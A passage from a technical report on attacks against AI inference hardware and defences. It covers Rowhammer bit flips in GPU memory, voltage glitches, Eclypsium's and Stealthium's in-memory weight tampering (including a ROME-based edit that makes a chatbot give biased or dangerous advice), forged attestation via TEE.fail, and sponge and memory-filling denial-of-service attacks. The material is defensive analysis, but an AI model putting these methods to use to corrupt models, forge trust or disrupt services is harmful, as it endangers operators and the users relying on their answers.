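GPUThor also did not alter a model's weights with ECC on. To do so directly, an attacker would need to flip three bits in the same 16 bytes, which hold eight 16-bit weights, and ECC would then wrongly change a fourth bit while trying to repair the error. If the four bits were random, at least one would be a weight's top exponent bit about 23% of the time. Such triple flips are rare, but an attacker needs only one suitable memory location and some influence over which data are stored there. Anyone who can take over the host can change the weights more easily.

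### NVIDIA's response

Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA published new guidance on 21 August. NVIDIA still recommends ECC but no longer considers it sufficient. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, the guidance advises operators to combine ECC with an IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review how customers share GPUs. NVIDIA also recommends its data-centre products where security matters more. A driver update alone can't fully fix the problem because the flaw is in the memory chips.

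The advice is sensible, but monitoring isn't fully reliable. Lin and colleagues found that the card's count of repaired errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and that the error ECC missed appeared in the count as a successful repair. Keeping customers who don't trust each other on separate cards is more dependable, but it costs more because each card is idle more of the time.

### What the attacker needs, and which chips are exposed

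All the GPU attacks require the attacker to run their own program on the card. Someone who can only send pictures or prompts to a model doesn't have enough control over its memory accesses. To change another customer's weights directly, the attacker must also have data in the same memory bank as the victim's. This can happen when customers take turns on a GPU and their data stay in its memory between turns.

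Two existing features of NVIDIA's GPUs prevent one customer from flipping bits in another customer's weights. Multi-Instance GPU gives each customer separate memory channels, and confidential computing gives the whole GPU to one customer's virtual machine. Neither feature helps if the owner of the machine runs a malicious program on it, such as an infected game or a downloaded model that comes with its own code.

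High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has resisted these attacks better so far. GPUHammer caused no flips on an A100 with HBM2e, and GPUThor caused none on an A30 with HBM2. But HBM is still a type of DRAM, and laboratory tests cited in the GPUHammer paper caused flips in HBM2 after about 20,000 accesses, not many more than the 12,300 to 15,800 that GPUThor's four cards needed. Some HBM chips also correct single errors internally, which may hide weak cells. The GPUThor paper warns that three flips in one block would defeat the A100's ECC too, but these attacks have not yet caused any flips on that card.

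Results for graphics cards also vary. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6 and found most of them vulnerable, while cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 resisted. GPUThor failed on several GPUs with GDDR6, including the newer L4 and L40, so the type of memory alone doesn't predict whether an attack will work.

None of these studies tested a TPU. Data-centre TPUs use HBM, and a customer who has a whole chip doesn't share its memory with anyone. A TPU has no hardware-managed cache to absorb repeated reads, which could help an attacker, but the compiler controls much of what reaches the memory. It is unknown whether anyone could cause bit flips in a TPU's memory.

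A small edge accelerator may be more exposed. Models that fit in the Edge TPU's 8 MB of SRAM are safe from Rowhammer while stored there, because SRAM doesn't hold bits as leaking charges. Larger models keep some of their weights in the host's DRAM, where any program on the host's CPU could attack them. Such boards often use LPDDR4, the type that needed the fewest accesses to flip a bit in the tests above. An attack can also come from the GPU built into a small computer's processor. *OpenGL GPU-Based Rowhammer Attack (Work in Progress)* (2025) describes one on a Raspberry Pi 4, whose GPU shares memory with the CPU.

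### Short faults in the computation

An attacker can also disturb the arithmetic without changing the weights. In each clock cycle, signals pass through a chain of logic gates, and a register stores the result when the cycle ends. At 700 MHz, a cycle lasts 1.43 nanoseconds. Suppose the slowest multiplication takes 1.3 nanoseconds. If a dip in the supply voltage slows the gates by 15%, the multiplication takes 1.5 nanoseconds, and the register stores an unfinished result. Shortening one clock cycle has the same effect. The last bits to settle are often the most significant ones, so the error can be large.

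A fault during computation usually affects one answer, and the next request runs normally. To make the skin classifier call a particular melanoma benign, the attacker would have to disturb the chip while it processes that patient's photograph, at a moment when the disturbance changes the result. A flipped weight, by contrast, keeps causing errors after the attacker leaves.

Some short faults have longer effects. In a systolic array that holds its weights in place, a wrong weight stays in its unit until the chip loads the next tile, so it can corrupt the results for a whole batch. If a fault corrupts a weight while the chip copies a model into memory, the error lasts as long as any other wrong weight stored there. A fault can also disrupt a security check. *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* (Amir, 2026) describes a voltage disturbance that removed a memory limit from an NVIDIA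 card.

Such faults usually require physical access, but Plundervolt, an attack published in 2019, used a software control to lower the voltage of Intel CPUs until they made multiplication errors, even inside SGX. The attacker needed administrative control of the machine, which a TEE is supposed to withstand.

### Comparing the defences

ECC is the only usual defence that repairs errors as well as finding them. In the GPUHammer tests, it slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, the newer Hopper and Blackwell cards with ECC built into their memory chips use it automatically.

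A checksum is a simpler defense. The operator adds up a group of weights when loading the model and checks the total later. The weights 5, −2, 7 and 1 add up to 11. If a flip turns 5 into −123, the total becomes −117, which reveals the error. But an attacker who can also flip the top bit of −2 turns it into 126, and −123 + 126 + 7 + 1 is 11 again. Simple checksums therefore usually catch accidental flips but can miss those chosen by an attacker who knows the method.

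A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of the data that changes unpredictably when any bit changes, so nobody can plan such a cancellation. It suits inference because the weights should never change. The operator computes the hash once from a trusted copy, then recalculates it at intervals from the weights in memory. A TPU 8i can read its entire memory in about 33 milliseconds, so reading it once a minute would use less than 0.1% of its memory bandwidth, though calculating the hash would take additional work. At 100 requests a second, up to 6,000 answers could be wrong before the next check. Checking authentication tags at each read closes this gap. The hash should also cover the model's code, since GPUBreach and the compiled-model attacks did not alter the weights.

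None of these methods notices an error in the arithmetic. For that, the chip can check the multiplication itself, as Huang and Abraham proposed in 1984. Suppose a layer has two outputs:

y₁ = 1·x₁ + 2·x₂

y₂ = 3·x₁ + 4·x₂

The sum of the outputs must equal 4·x₁ + 6·x₂. For the inputs 5 and 6, the outputs are 17 and 39, which add up to 56, and 4·5 + 6·6 is also 56. If a fault turns 39 into 167, the totals no longer match. The numbers 4 and 6 come from the original weights, so the check also detects a weight that changed after loading. For a layer with 256 outputs, the check adds one more output, or about 0.4% more multiplications. Floating-point rounding makes the totals differ slightly even without a fault, so the chip has to tolerate small mismatches, and a small change such as OneFlip's might go undetected.

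Fault sensors detect the conditions that cause errors rather than the errors themselves. One common design sends a signal down a chain of gates and measures how far it gets in one clock cycle. If the voltage drops or the cycle is too short, the signal falls short, and the chip can stop or repeat the calculation. A sensitive sensor may react to ordinary changes in load, which are large when thousands of multipliers start at once. This design won't detect Rowhammer, which happens in the memory chips while the accelerator's clock and voltage are normal.

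| Defence | Flipped weights | Faults in the arithmetic | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECC | Repairs one flip per block, detects two | No | Can mistake three flips for one |
| Simple checksum | Detects most | No | Attackers can make flips cancel |
| Cryptographic hash | Detects all at the next check | No | Wrong answers until then |
| Checked multiplication | Detects large changes | Detects large errors | Rounding hides small errors |
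| Fault sensors | No | Detects many causes | False alarms |

For a cloud service, ECC and regular hashing are probably the best combination, because attackers are more likely to be running a program on the machine than to have physical access to the board. A device that its owner might attack also needs sensors or checked multiplication. When a check fails, reloading the model corrects the weights but leaves the weak memory cell in place, and the attacker can flip it again. The operator also has to stop using that row of memory or remove the attacking program. NVIDIA's cards replace a row automatically after an error that ECC can't repair, but each bank has only eight spare rows, which GPUThor used up in 18 hours.

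## Weights changed after loading, and what a server can prove about itself

An attacker who controls a server's privileged software or management hardware can overwrite weights without Rowhammer. ECC does not detect the change, because the memory computes a new error-correcting code for every ordinary write. *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, which the American security company Eclypsium published on 29 October 2026, describes such an attack. Eclypsium had shared the research with CNN, where Lyngaas (2026) reported it in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*.

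### What Eclypsium changed

Eclypsium altered the weights of a chatbot's model while the model was running on an NVIDIA platform. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that the altered model gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) describes the increase as considerable. An altered model also advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. The attack took less than a minute, and users had no sign of it.

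Neither article gives the probabilities before and after the change. Two questions can't show how much it affected the model's other answers, which matters because an operator might notice a model that had become worse at everything. At CNN's request, two independent hardware security experts looked at the findings and considered them credible. Eclypsium briefed the National Security Agency and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

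Eclypsium warns that a subtle change could bias a model towards writing code with a particular weakness, such as a sloppy check of security certificates (Geller, 2026, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*). This bias would be harder to spot than bad medical advice, and the weakness would remain in the customer's software after the operator had repaired the model.

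### The access it takes

Kalaycı reports that the attacker needs access to one of two components and that certain protections have to be off, so someone who can only send prompts to the chatbot can't do any of this. One is the data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system. It can read and write the server's memory without going through the main CPU. The other is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server's board that lets administrators restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely.

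Attackers get into such controllers. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in AMI's widely used BMC software that let an attacker skip the login, and by June CISA had added it to its list of flaws that attackers were exploiting.

An IOMMU should stop a hijacked DPU from writing to memory it isn't permitted to access, but operators sometimes have a reason to loosen such controls, because they can slow down direct transfers between GPUs. The documentation for NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, includes instructions to disable a related PCIe check on machines without virtualisation when it interferes with these transfers. Some fast AI servers therefore plausibly run in the state the attack requires, but the demonstration doesn't establish how many.

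Geller describes the host machine, including its operating system, kernel (the core of the operating system) and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. An attacker who already controls the kernel doesn't need a DPU. The advantage of attacking firmware, the built-in software of components such as the BMC, is that it survives an operating system reinstall and security programs on the host usually can't inspect it.

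### Changing one answer and leaving the rest

A published technique called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which other researchers developed in 2022 for correcting facts in language models, makes a targeted change. It treats one layer as a kind of lookup table. A list of numbers k represents the subject, such as chest pain, and the layer's output for k influences what the model writes about it. In simplified form, the edit is

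new weights = old weights + (wanted output − old output) · kᵀ / (kᵀ · k)

where kᵀ is k written as a row.

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

y₁ = 2·x₁ + 1·x₂

y₂ = 0·x₁ + 3·x₂

If k is (1, 0), the output is (2, 0). To make it (5, 0), the formula changes the 2 to a 5 and leaves the other three weights alone. A second subject, represented by (0, 1), still gives (1, 3). A third subject that slightly resembles the first, represented by (1, 1), gives (6, 3) instead of (3, 3). The full method reduces such side effects by accounting for the inputs the layer commonly receives, but it can't remove them all.

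In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) describe using ROME to attack a model in their own laboratory in October 2026. A malicious Python module running alongside the model rewrote the weights in the GPU's memory. The attack requires only that the operator install a poisoned software package, and it needs no access to firmware. Their employer, Stealthium, sells a GPU monitor, which the article presents as a way to trace such changes to the code responsible.

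Once the edit is ready, an attack can plausibly take less than a minute. In Llama 3 8B, one matrix suitable for this technique has 4,096 by 14,336 weights, or about 59 million. At 16 bits each, they take up 117 MB, which a 50 GB/s connection can transfer in a little over two milliseconds. Finding a good edit takes longer, but an attacker can do that beforehand on a copy of the model.

*Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes a passage of the report that lists LoRA-style additions and system prompts as targets alongside the weights. System prompts are the instructions an operator places before every conversation. An attacker can add a sentence to one without using any mathematics, and a check of the weights would miss the change.

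### NVIDIA's role and reply

何 and Kalaycı present NVIDIA as the maker of the attacked platform, responding to someone else's findings. But Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) states that NVIDIA "partnered with Eclypsium" on the demonstration, and International Business Times also calls the research a partnership. Eclypsium had already joined Inception, NVIDIA's programme for start-ups, as it announced in December 2025 (Eclypsium, 2025). A reader of the first two articles could easily mistake a joint demonstration for an attack that took NVIDIA by surprise.

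According to 何, NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong protections on memory access block this route. This is consistent with Eclypsium's account, since its attack needs those protections off. NVIDIA describes a properly configured server, while Eclypsium points out that the protection depends on how operators configure and use it.

The press accounts also mention a new NVIDIA platform for controlling AI agents, probably the Open Agent Safety Platform, which NVIDIA presented on 28 September, a month before the demonstration. It is meant to monitor what agents do, so it doesn't fix the weakness used in this attack.

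Eclypsium also has a product to sell, which looks for compromised firmware and exposed management controllers in AI servers, and the demonstration advertises it. The danger is still real. Security researchers have known for many years that a device with direct access to memory can change a running program, and it can change a model in memory too.

### A signature covers the file

Operators often check a model before using it. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue by listing every file with its cryptographic hash and adding a digital signature that covers the whole bundle. Changing a weight in a file changes the file's hash, so the check fails.

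Suppose the cloud company in the skin classifier example checks the signature at nine o'clock and loads the model. At ten, an attacker changes the weights in memory. A second check at eleven would still pass, because the signature describes the files on the disk, and those haven't changed. The Eclypsium report calls this difference between the verified files and the running model an "integrity gap".

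Hashing the memory at intervals would narrow the gap, but software often rearranges the weights as it loads them, rounds them to fewer bits or divides them among several GPUs. The hash of the memory then differs from the published hash of the file even when nothing is wrong. The operator therefore needs a new reference hash, computed right after loading on a machine known to be clean.

Another difficulty is that the checking program runs on the machine under suspicion. An attacker who controls the kernel can give it a clean copy of the weights to read, or replace its result. The Cloud Security Alliance describes the same problem with eBPF, a way of running small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel. Linux checks these programs only when it loads them, and an attacker may later compromise the program that supplies the monitoring data. A framework from MITRE, an American research organisation,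 therefore treats the hardware, the installed software and the running state as three layers that need separate checks.

### Attestation step by step

A TEE uses hardware to prevent the host's software from changing the weights in memory, instead of repeatedly searching for changes. Attestation lets the start-up that owns the skin classifier confirm remotely that its weights are going to a real TEE running the right program. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* says attestation depends on three things: the manufacturer endorses each device's identity, the device produces signed claims, and a verifier compares the claims with a policy.

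The process begins in the factory, where the manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Only the chip can sign with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

When the server starts, the chip hashes the first piece of software before running it. That software hashes the next piece, and so on. The chip combines the results in a register that software can add to but can't overwrite:

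new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

The final value depends on every program in the chain and on their order. If an attacker replaces the second of five programs, the final value changes, and no later program can restore the expected value.

The start-up now sends the server a random number. The chip signs a statement that contains this number, the register's value and a public key that the TEE has just generated. The random number lets the start-up check that the statement is new and not a recording from before an attack. The public key ties the statement to one TEE. Without it, a dishonest operator could forward a genuine statement from a different machine.

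The start-up checks the signature, the manufacturer's certificate and the list of programs it is willing to trust. If everything matches, it encrypts the key for its weights with the TEE's public key and sends the encrypted key, which only the TEE can decrypt. NVIDIA describes a system for cloud containers (packaged programs) in which a key broker does this automatically and the model stays encrypted until the check succeeds.

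Attestation proves that someone with a certified key signed certain measurements. It can't prove that the measured programs have no bugs or that the key is still secret, so NVIDIA goes too far in calling it a mathematical proof that the environment is secure.

The measurements may also cover less than a customer expects. According to Intel, attestation mainly covers system startup and leaves a notable gap afterwards. For a virtual machine, the statement often covers only the firmware, or the firmware and the kernel, so programs that start later don't appear in it. Intel suggests filling the gap with IMA, a part of Linux that hashes files as the system opens them. This adds later programs to the record, but it measures the files rather than the memory they are loaded into.

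A TEE should have stopped the attack through the DPU in Eclypsium's demonstration, because the CPU doesn't let an untrusted device write to a TEE's private memory. A TEE wouldn't have stopped Stojaczyk and Tinoco's Python module, which runs inside the protected area with the operator's permission. If the module was present at the start, the attestation would include it, but the customer would have to recognise one bad package among hundreds.

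### Bringing the GPU inside

A CPU's TEE does little to protect a language model if the weights have to leave it to reach the GPU. With the H100, NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode in which the GPU has its own certified key and produces its own signed statement. The protected virtual machine on the CPU checks that statement, then sets up an encrypted connection for exchanging data and commands with the GPU over PCIe. The GPU also blocks the host from reading its protected memory. The weights are unencrypted in the H100's HBM, so this design relies on the package around the chip and its memory to protect them.

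NVIDIA says that confidential containers also prevent the host from reading the model, prompts or answers during processing, and that the system unpacks programs only inside the protected area.

NVIDIA says inference may slow down on Blackwell, the generation after the H100, because each piece of work sent to the GPU takes longer to start and encrypted transfers from the CPU have less bandwidth. The delay in starting matters less for longer pieces of work. If security adds 5 microseconds to each start, a 20-microsecond calculation takes 25% longer, but a 2-millisecond calculation takes only 0.25% longer. A service that handles many requests together therefore loses less speed than one that handles them one at a time. Both still lose far less speed than they would with homomorphic encryption.

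### Two services that keep prompts from their operators

A paper on confidential inference by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs separates two aims, protecting the user's data and protecting the model. The start-up with the skin classifier needs both protections on somebody else's machine. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes work with the company Tinfoil to keep a proprietary model secret on outside servers. Apple and Google own both the models and the machines in their private cloud services, so they have to protect the user's data, mainly from themselves.

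Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. The servers use Apple's chips and a reduced version of its operating system, with no remote login for administrators. Apple records the measurements of every software release in a public log that it can add to but can't alter without detection. Before sending anything, the iPhone checks that a server's attested software matches an entry in the log, then encrypts the request for that server. The server deletes the data after answering and creates new storage keys at each restart.

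Apple also tries to prevent anyone from singling out a user. An outside company relays each request and hides the user's internet address from Apple, but can't read the request itself. The servers that distribute requests receive only the details they need to choose a model, so an attacker who has taken over one server can't easily steer a particular person's requests to it. Apple designed this with physical attacks in mind, since even a perfect break-in to one server would expose a random sample of requests rather than those of a chosen target.

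Google's Private AI Compute followed in November 2025, initially for features on Pixel phones such as suggestions and summaries of recordings. The phone checks a server's attestation and sets up an encrypted connection to it. That server passes the request through other attested services to models running on TPUs. Google uses AMD's TEE for isolation and memory encryption, and a hardened TPU platform with no shell access, so administrators can't log in and type commands. Google announced the TPU 8tx, which has its own TEE, a year after the service started. Outside companies run relays here too, and anonymous tokens separate permission to use the service from the user's identity.

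| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Google Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Apple's own | TPUs, with AMD CPUs |
| Hidden from the operator by design | Request, answer and internet address | Request, answer and internet address |
| Outside scrutiny | Published software images, research tools and rewards of up to $1 million | Review by the security firm NCC Group |
| Still visible to the operator | Details for choosing a model, timing and amount of traffic | Timing and amount of traffic |
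| Still to be trusted | Apple's chips and certificates | Google's hardware and internal systems |

Apple publishes the software images that run on its servers, the source code of some important components, and a virtual environment in which researchers can run the software on a Mac. It gave auditors and selected researchers early access, then opened the tools to everyone in October 2024. Outsiders can look for mistakes for as long as they like, but they do so on their own computers, not on Apple's servers.

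For Google, NCC Group examined the design and parts of the implementation between April and September 2025. It found that the timing of traffic through the relay could, under some conditions, reveal who had sent a request. If a request enters the relay and one leaves 30 milliseconds later with no others in between, they are clearly the same request, but the match is much less certain if a thousand users send requests in that time. Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system at once. NCC Group also found three problems in the attestation software that could have allowed attacks on the protocol or interrupted the service. Google said it was working on them.

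NCC Group concluded that Google had strongly limited the danger of outsiders or unexpected programs seeing users' data, unless Google as an organisation decided otherwise. The system depends on proprietary hardware and on Google's central software for managing its data centres. The same important exception probably applies to Apple. A company that makes the chips, certifies their keys and writes the software could in principle certify a false server that reports whatever measurements the phone expects. Apple's public log would make many other kinds of cheating visible, but it can't rule this one out. These services protect users well against a curious employee or a thief who has broken into part of the network, but less well against a determined owner.

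### TEE.fail and the forged statement

Attestation depends on keeping the signing key secret. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed in *TEE.fail* that they could obtain this key from an up-to-date Intel server. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between a DDR5 memory module and its socket and records the data passing through. They needed physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which a dishonest operator has.

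The memory was encrypted, but without the version numbers that the accelerator designs use. Intel's earlier SGX kept a tree of version numbers, which limited how much memory SGX could protect, and Intel dropped the tree when extending the protection to whole servers. With the newer method, the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted string, so an observer can recognise the string when it reappears, even without being able to read it.

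This is enough to expose a signing key, because a common kind of digital signature depends on a second secret. The computer picks a random number k for each signature and calculates

s = (z + r · d) / k

where d is the secret key, z is the hash of the message, and r and s are the published signature. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed number n. Someone who learns k can turn the formula round:

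d = (s · k − z) / r

A toy version uses n = 11, d = 7, k = 3, z = 5 and r = 2. (In a real signature, r follows from k.) The sum z + r · d is 19, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by n. Dividing 8 by k modulo 11 gives s = 10, because 3 × 10 = 30 also leaves 8. An observer who has discovered k can recover the whole key, d, from this one signature. The observer calculates s · k − z = 10 × 3 − 5 = 25, which leaves 3, and divides that by r modulo 11. The result is 7, because 2 × 7 = 14 also leaves 3.

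The signing program works through k in small pieces and stores intermediate values. It runs in constant time, but the repeated strings in memory show which intermediate values are the same, and the researchers could reconstruct k from this pattern.

The keys they obtained included the one an Intel server uses to certify its attestation statements. With it, they could sign a statement that a TEE was running when there was none. On AMD servers, they extracted signing keys that ordinary software kept inside a protected virtual machine. This worked even with a newer AMD feature that hides the encrypted strings from the host's software, because the feature can't hide them from a device on the memory's wires.

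The researchers exploited the CPU's weakness, without breaking into an NVIDIA GPU or extracting a key from one. The protected virtual machine on the CPU is supposed to check the GPU and keep the connection to it secret. With a forged CPU statement, an attacker can run that virtual machine without protection and still convince the customer that it is protected. The GPU's statement wasn't tied to a particular virtual machine, so the attacker could also present a real statement from a GPU elsewhere. In the skin classifier example, the start-up would see two valid signatures and send the key to its weights, and the operator could then read the weights and the hospital's photographs.

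An attacker can buy one genuine server, extract its key with a probe at home, and use the key to sign statements for unprotected machines anywhere until the manufacturer finds out and revokes the certificate.

Two related attacks had appeared a few weeks earlier, both against the older DDR4 memory. WireTap, from some of the same researchers, extracted an attestation key from SGX by observing memory traffic. Battering RAM, from a group led by KU Leuven, used a device costing about $50 to redirect memory accesses. It could replay old encrypted data and defeated protections in both SGX and AMD's equivalent.

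### How the vendors answered

Intel and AMD replied that their products don't promise protection against physical attacks of this sort. AMD said it didn't plan a fix. Intel said that fully protecting memory against tampering and replay would make servers considerably more expensive to own. NVIDIA said that physical security in data centres adds to the hardware's protection.

These answers are consistent with the vendors' technical documents but are hard to reconcile with how companies sell the technology. The promise that a customer needn't trust the operator is most valuable when the operator might be dishonest, and the operator has physical access to the server. If the protection depends on a guarded building, the customer still has to trust whoever employs the guards.

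How much this matters depends on the service. Google's employees can't casually attach equipment to a memory socket in one of its data centres, and Google says it has secured the machines against physical theft of data. But its design uses AMD's technology, so its protection depends partly on those physical safeguards. Apple's chips for Macs have their memory inside the package. If Apple's servers are built the same way, they have no memory socket for such a device, and an attacker would need a more delicate method.

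A verifier can also keep a list of individual chips that someone has inspected and installed in a known building, and reject a statement from any other chip even if it is valid under the manufacturer's certificate. A key extracted from a server bought second-hand would then be useless. Apple already does something similar. It photographs the components of each server during manufacture, checks the machine again on arrival at the data centre, and issues certificates to the servers it has approved. This is easy for a company that builds and runs all its own servers. A hospital renting an H100 from a small cloud company would have to find somebody it trusts to keep the list.

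## Slowing down or stopping an inference service

Attestation can assure a hospital that its photographs go to the right program, but not that an answer will come back in time. On some systems, an attacker can delay the answer with an ordinary-looking input, without using a probe or flipping a bit. This is possible because two inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of computation.

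### Sponge examples

In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) searched for the inputs that made a network use the most energy or time. They began with a pool of random inputs, measured how much energy or time each one took, kept the highest tenth, and recombined and altered those to make the next pool. This method works without knowledge of the model. For image networks whose weights they knew, they also used gradients to find pictures that produced large activations and few zeros.

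Sponge examples are inputs designed to make a neural network use more energy or take longer to run. "Sponge Examples: Energy-Latency Attacks on Neural Networks" reports tests of them on an Intel server CPU, an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti and a simulated accelerator that skips calculations involving zeros. In one English-to-German translation test, a sponge example used 239 joules on the GPU, compared with 8.6 for a normal input of the same length, and took 24 times as long. On the simulated accelerator, the energy rose 31-fold. For image classifiers, the increase was only 1% to 3%.

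Language models were more vulnerable because texts of the same length can require different amounts of computation. The 16 letters of "Athazagoraphobia" make four tokens, but a single typing error raises that to seven. The translation can also get longer. Shumailov and colleagues used 50-character inputs to raise the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. They suspected that Azure cached earlier answers, and if the 1-millisecond baseline included cached answers, the 6,000-fold increase overstates the extra computation.

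### What an attacker can gain from zeros

Sponge examples have almost no effect on a chip that does the same work for every image. A systolic array, for example, may draw slightly more power when fewer input values are zero, but it takes no longer to produce a result.

If the chip skips zeros, the possible gain depends on how much it normally skips:

largest increase in work = 1 / (1 − share normally skipped)

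If a chip normally skips 60% of its multiplications, an input that prevents all skipping makes it do 100 for every 40 it would normally do, or 2.5 times as many. If the chip normally skips only 20%, the most an input can cause is 1.25 times as many. Total energy rises by a smaller factor because the chip also uses energy for other things. If multiplications normally use half the energy, doing 2.5 times as many raises the total to 1.75 times its normal level.

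This explains the small effect on image classifiers. For ordinary pictures on ResNet-18, skipping zeros and compressing memory traffic saved the simulated accelerator only 13% of its energy. Even a sponge example that eliminated all these savings could not have increased energy use by more than 15%, and the best one increased it by 3%. An attacker may not need a long search to achieve this, because *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) reports similar effects with plain, uniform images.

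An attacker who can influence training may do better. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) trained networks to produce few zeros for every input. The attacker needs to control only some training updates, which is plausible when an outside firm does the training or many devices contribute to it. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, energy use in a simulator rose by a factor of up to 1.57 while accuracy stayed within three percentage points. That increase would cancel a saving of 36%. Meyers describes a similar manipulation that raised the power consumption of an FPGA accelerator. Cinà and colleagues found that repairing such a model may be too expensive for most users.

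Energy use depends most on the data in chips for spiking neural networks, whose neurons exchange brief pulses and use almost no energy when there are none. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, multiplied the work of three such networks by 1.5 to 2.6 with inputs tailored to each recording, and the answer stayed the same in at least 98% of cases. Tailoring can take minutes per input, which is far too slow for a live camera, so they also computed one fixed pattern, in about a minute, and added it to every input. This multiplied the work by only 1.09 to 1.24 and changed more of the answers. They suggest that a fixed light in a camera's view could deliver the pattern, but they haven't tried it. They estimated the energy from published figures for Intel's Loihi chip instead of measuring it.

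Even a small increase in power consumption matters for a battery-powered device. A sensor that normally runs for 100 hours would last 81 hours if its total consumption rose to 1.24 times the normal level, or 93 hours if only the chip's consumption rose by that factor and the chip normally accounted for a third of the total. The owner would still get mostly correct answers without delay, and might blame the shorter running time on an ageing battery.

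### Making a model talk for longer

Regular arithmetic doesn't protect a language model, because longer answers take more steps. If each token takes 20 milliseconds, a 200-token answer takes 4 seconds, and one that reaches a 4,000-token limit takes 80 seconds. This 20-fold slowdown depends on the limit the operator sets, so halving the limit would halve the slowdown. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* warns that many published figures also depend on such limits. It cites a survey of 1,455 public translation models, of which 1,370 allowed 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs.

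Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, so an attacker can make them generate more text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, trained a model to write short, natural-looking questions that lead to very long reasoning. The questions produced 18,759 tokens on average, six to seven times as many as ordinary questions did. Filters that checked both question and answer missed 98.4% of them. Customers on a flat subscription pay nothing extra for the added tokens, so the provider bears the cost.

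In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, malicious requests made up 10% of traffic but took 64.3% of computing time, roughly halving throughput for everyone else. On average, each malicious request must therefore have used about 16 times as much computing time as a normal one. Tokens late in a long answer take more time than early ones, which may explain part of the gap between 16 and six or seven, but the simulation probably represents worse conditions than usual.

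The attacker can also tamper with the model instead of the question. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* cites an attack called BitHydra, in which flipping one to four bits in the weights stopped language models from ending their answers, so every reply ran to the length limit. Another attack, RepetitionCurse, used repetitive text to send all tokens to the same few experts of a mixture-of-experts model. When the experts are on different chips, a few chips then do most of the work while the others wait. The attack made Mixtral-8x7B about three times as slow.

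### Delaying other people's answers

A request for a long answer mainly delays the person who sent it, because modern serving software uses continuous batching, which lets a new request start as soon as any other finishes. When Wang, Fan and colleagues filled half to three quarters of a server's traffic with requests for very long answers in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026), other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token.

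Filling the memory does far more harm. All running requests keep their KV caches in the same GPU memory, and each cache grows as its text gets longer. If the memory has room for 100 blocks and 95 are in use, the first request in the queue has to wait if it needs ten. On a first-come, first-served system, the request behind it also waits, even if it needs only two. When memory runs out partway through an answer, the software interrupts a request and later has to recompute or reload that request's cache.

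Wang and colleagues designed an attack that keeps the memory at this point. An attacker can estimate how full the memory is from the pauses between tokens in their own answers, because the pauses lengthen as the caches grow. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on one NVIDIA L40S. The first three attacks in the table aim only to make the model produce long answers.

| Attack | Malicious requests | Price at typical token rates | Other users' average wait for the first token |
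|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0.15 s |
| Engorgio | 4,613 | $1.18 | 0.12 s |
| LoopLLM | 295 | $0.80 | 1.80 s |
| ExtendAttack | 529 | $0.92 | 0.85 s |
| Filling the memory, plain prompts | 180 | $0.75 | 11.05 s |
| Filling the memory, ExtendAttack prompts | 73 | $0.42 | 35.95 s |

With plain prompts on another model, Gemma3-12B-it, the wait rose from 0.13 to 97.83 seconds. In Wang and colleagues' own table, LoopLLM made other users wait 12 times as long, although they conclude that attacks based on long answers alone are largely ineffective. On a third model, ExtendAttack alone caused a wait of 13.29 seconds, not much less than the combined attack's 16.08 seconds. Long answers also use memory, so they start to harm other users once it is full.

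Flooding, the older way to overload a service, relies on the number of requests. To double the load on a service that handles 100 requests a second, a flooder has to send another 100 a second. If each malicious request takes 20 times the normal work, five a second are enough, and a limit that only counts requests may not stop the attack.

Some attacks need no extra requests. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* cites GateDrain, an attack on systems in which a small model on the device handles easy inputs and passes uncertain ones to a larger model in the cloud. Slightly altered pictures made the small model uncertain, raising the share it passed on from 46.3% to 99.9%.

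An attacker who can run a program on the same GPU may be able to stop the service by causing memory errors that ECC can't repair, as GPUThor did. If that happened every ten minutes and each restart took two minutes, the service would be down a fifth of the time.

### Limits, quotas and spare capacity

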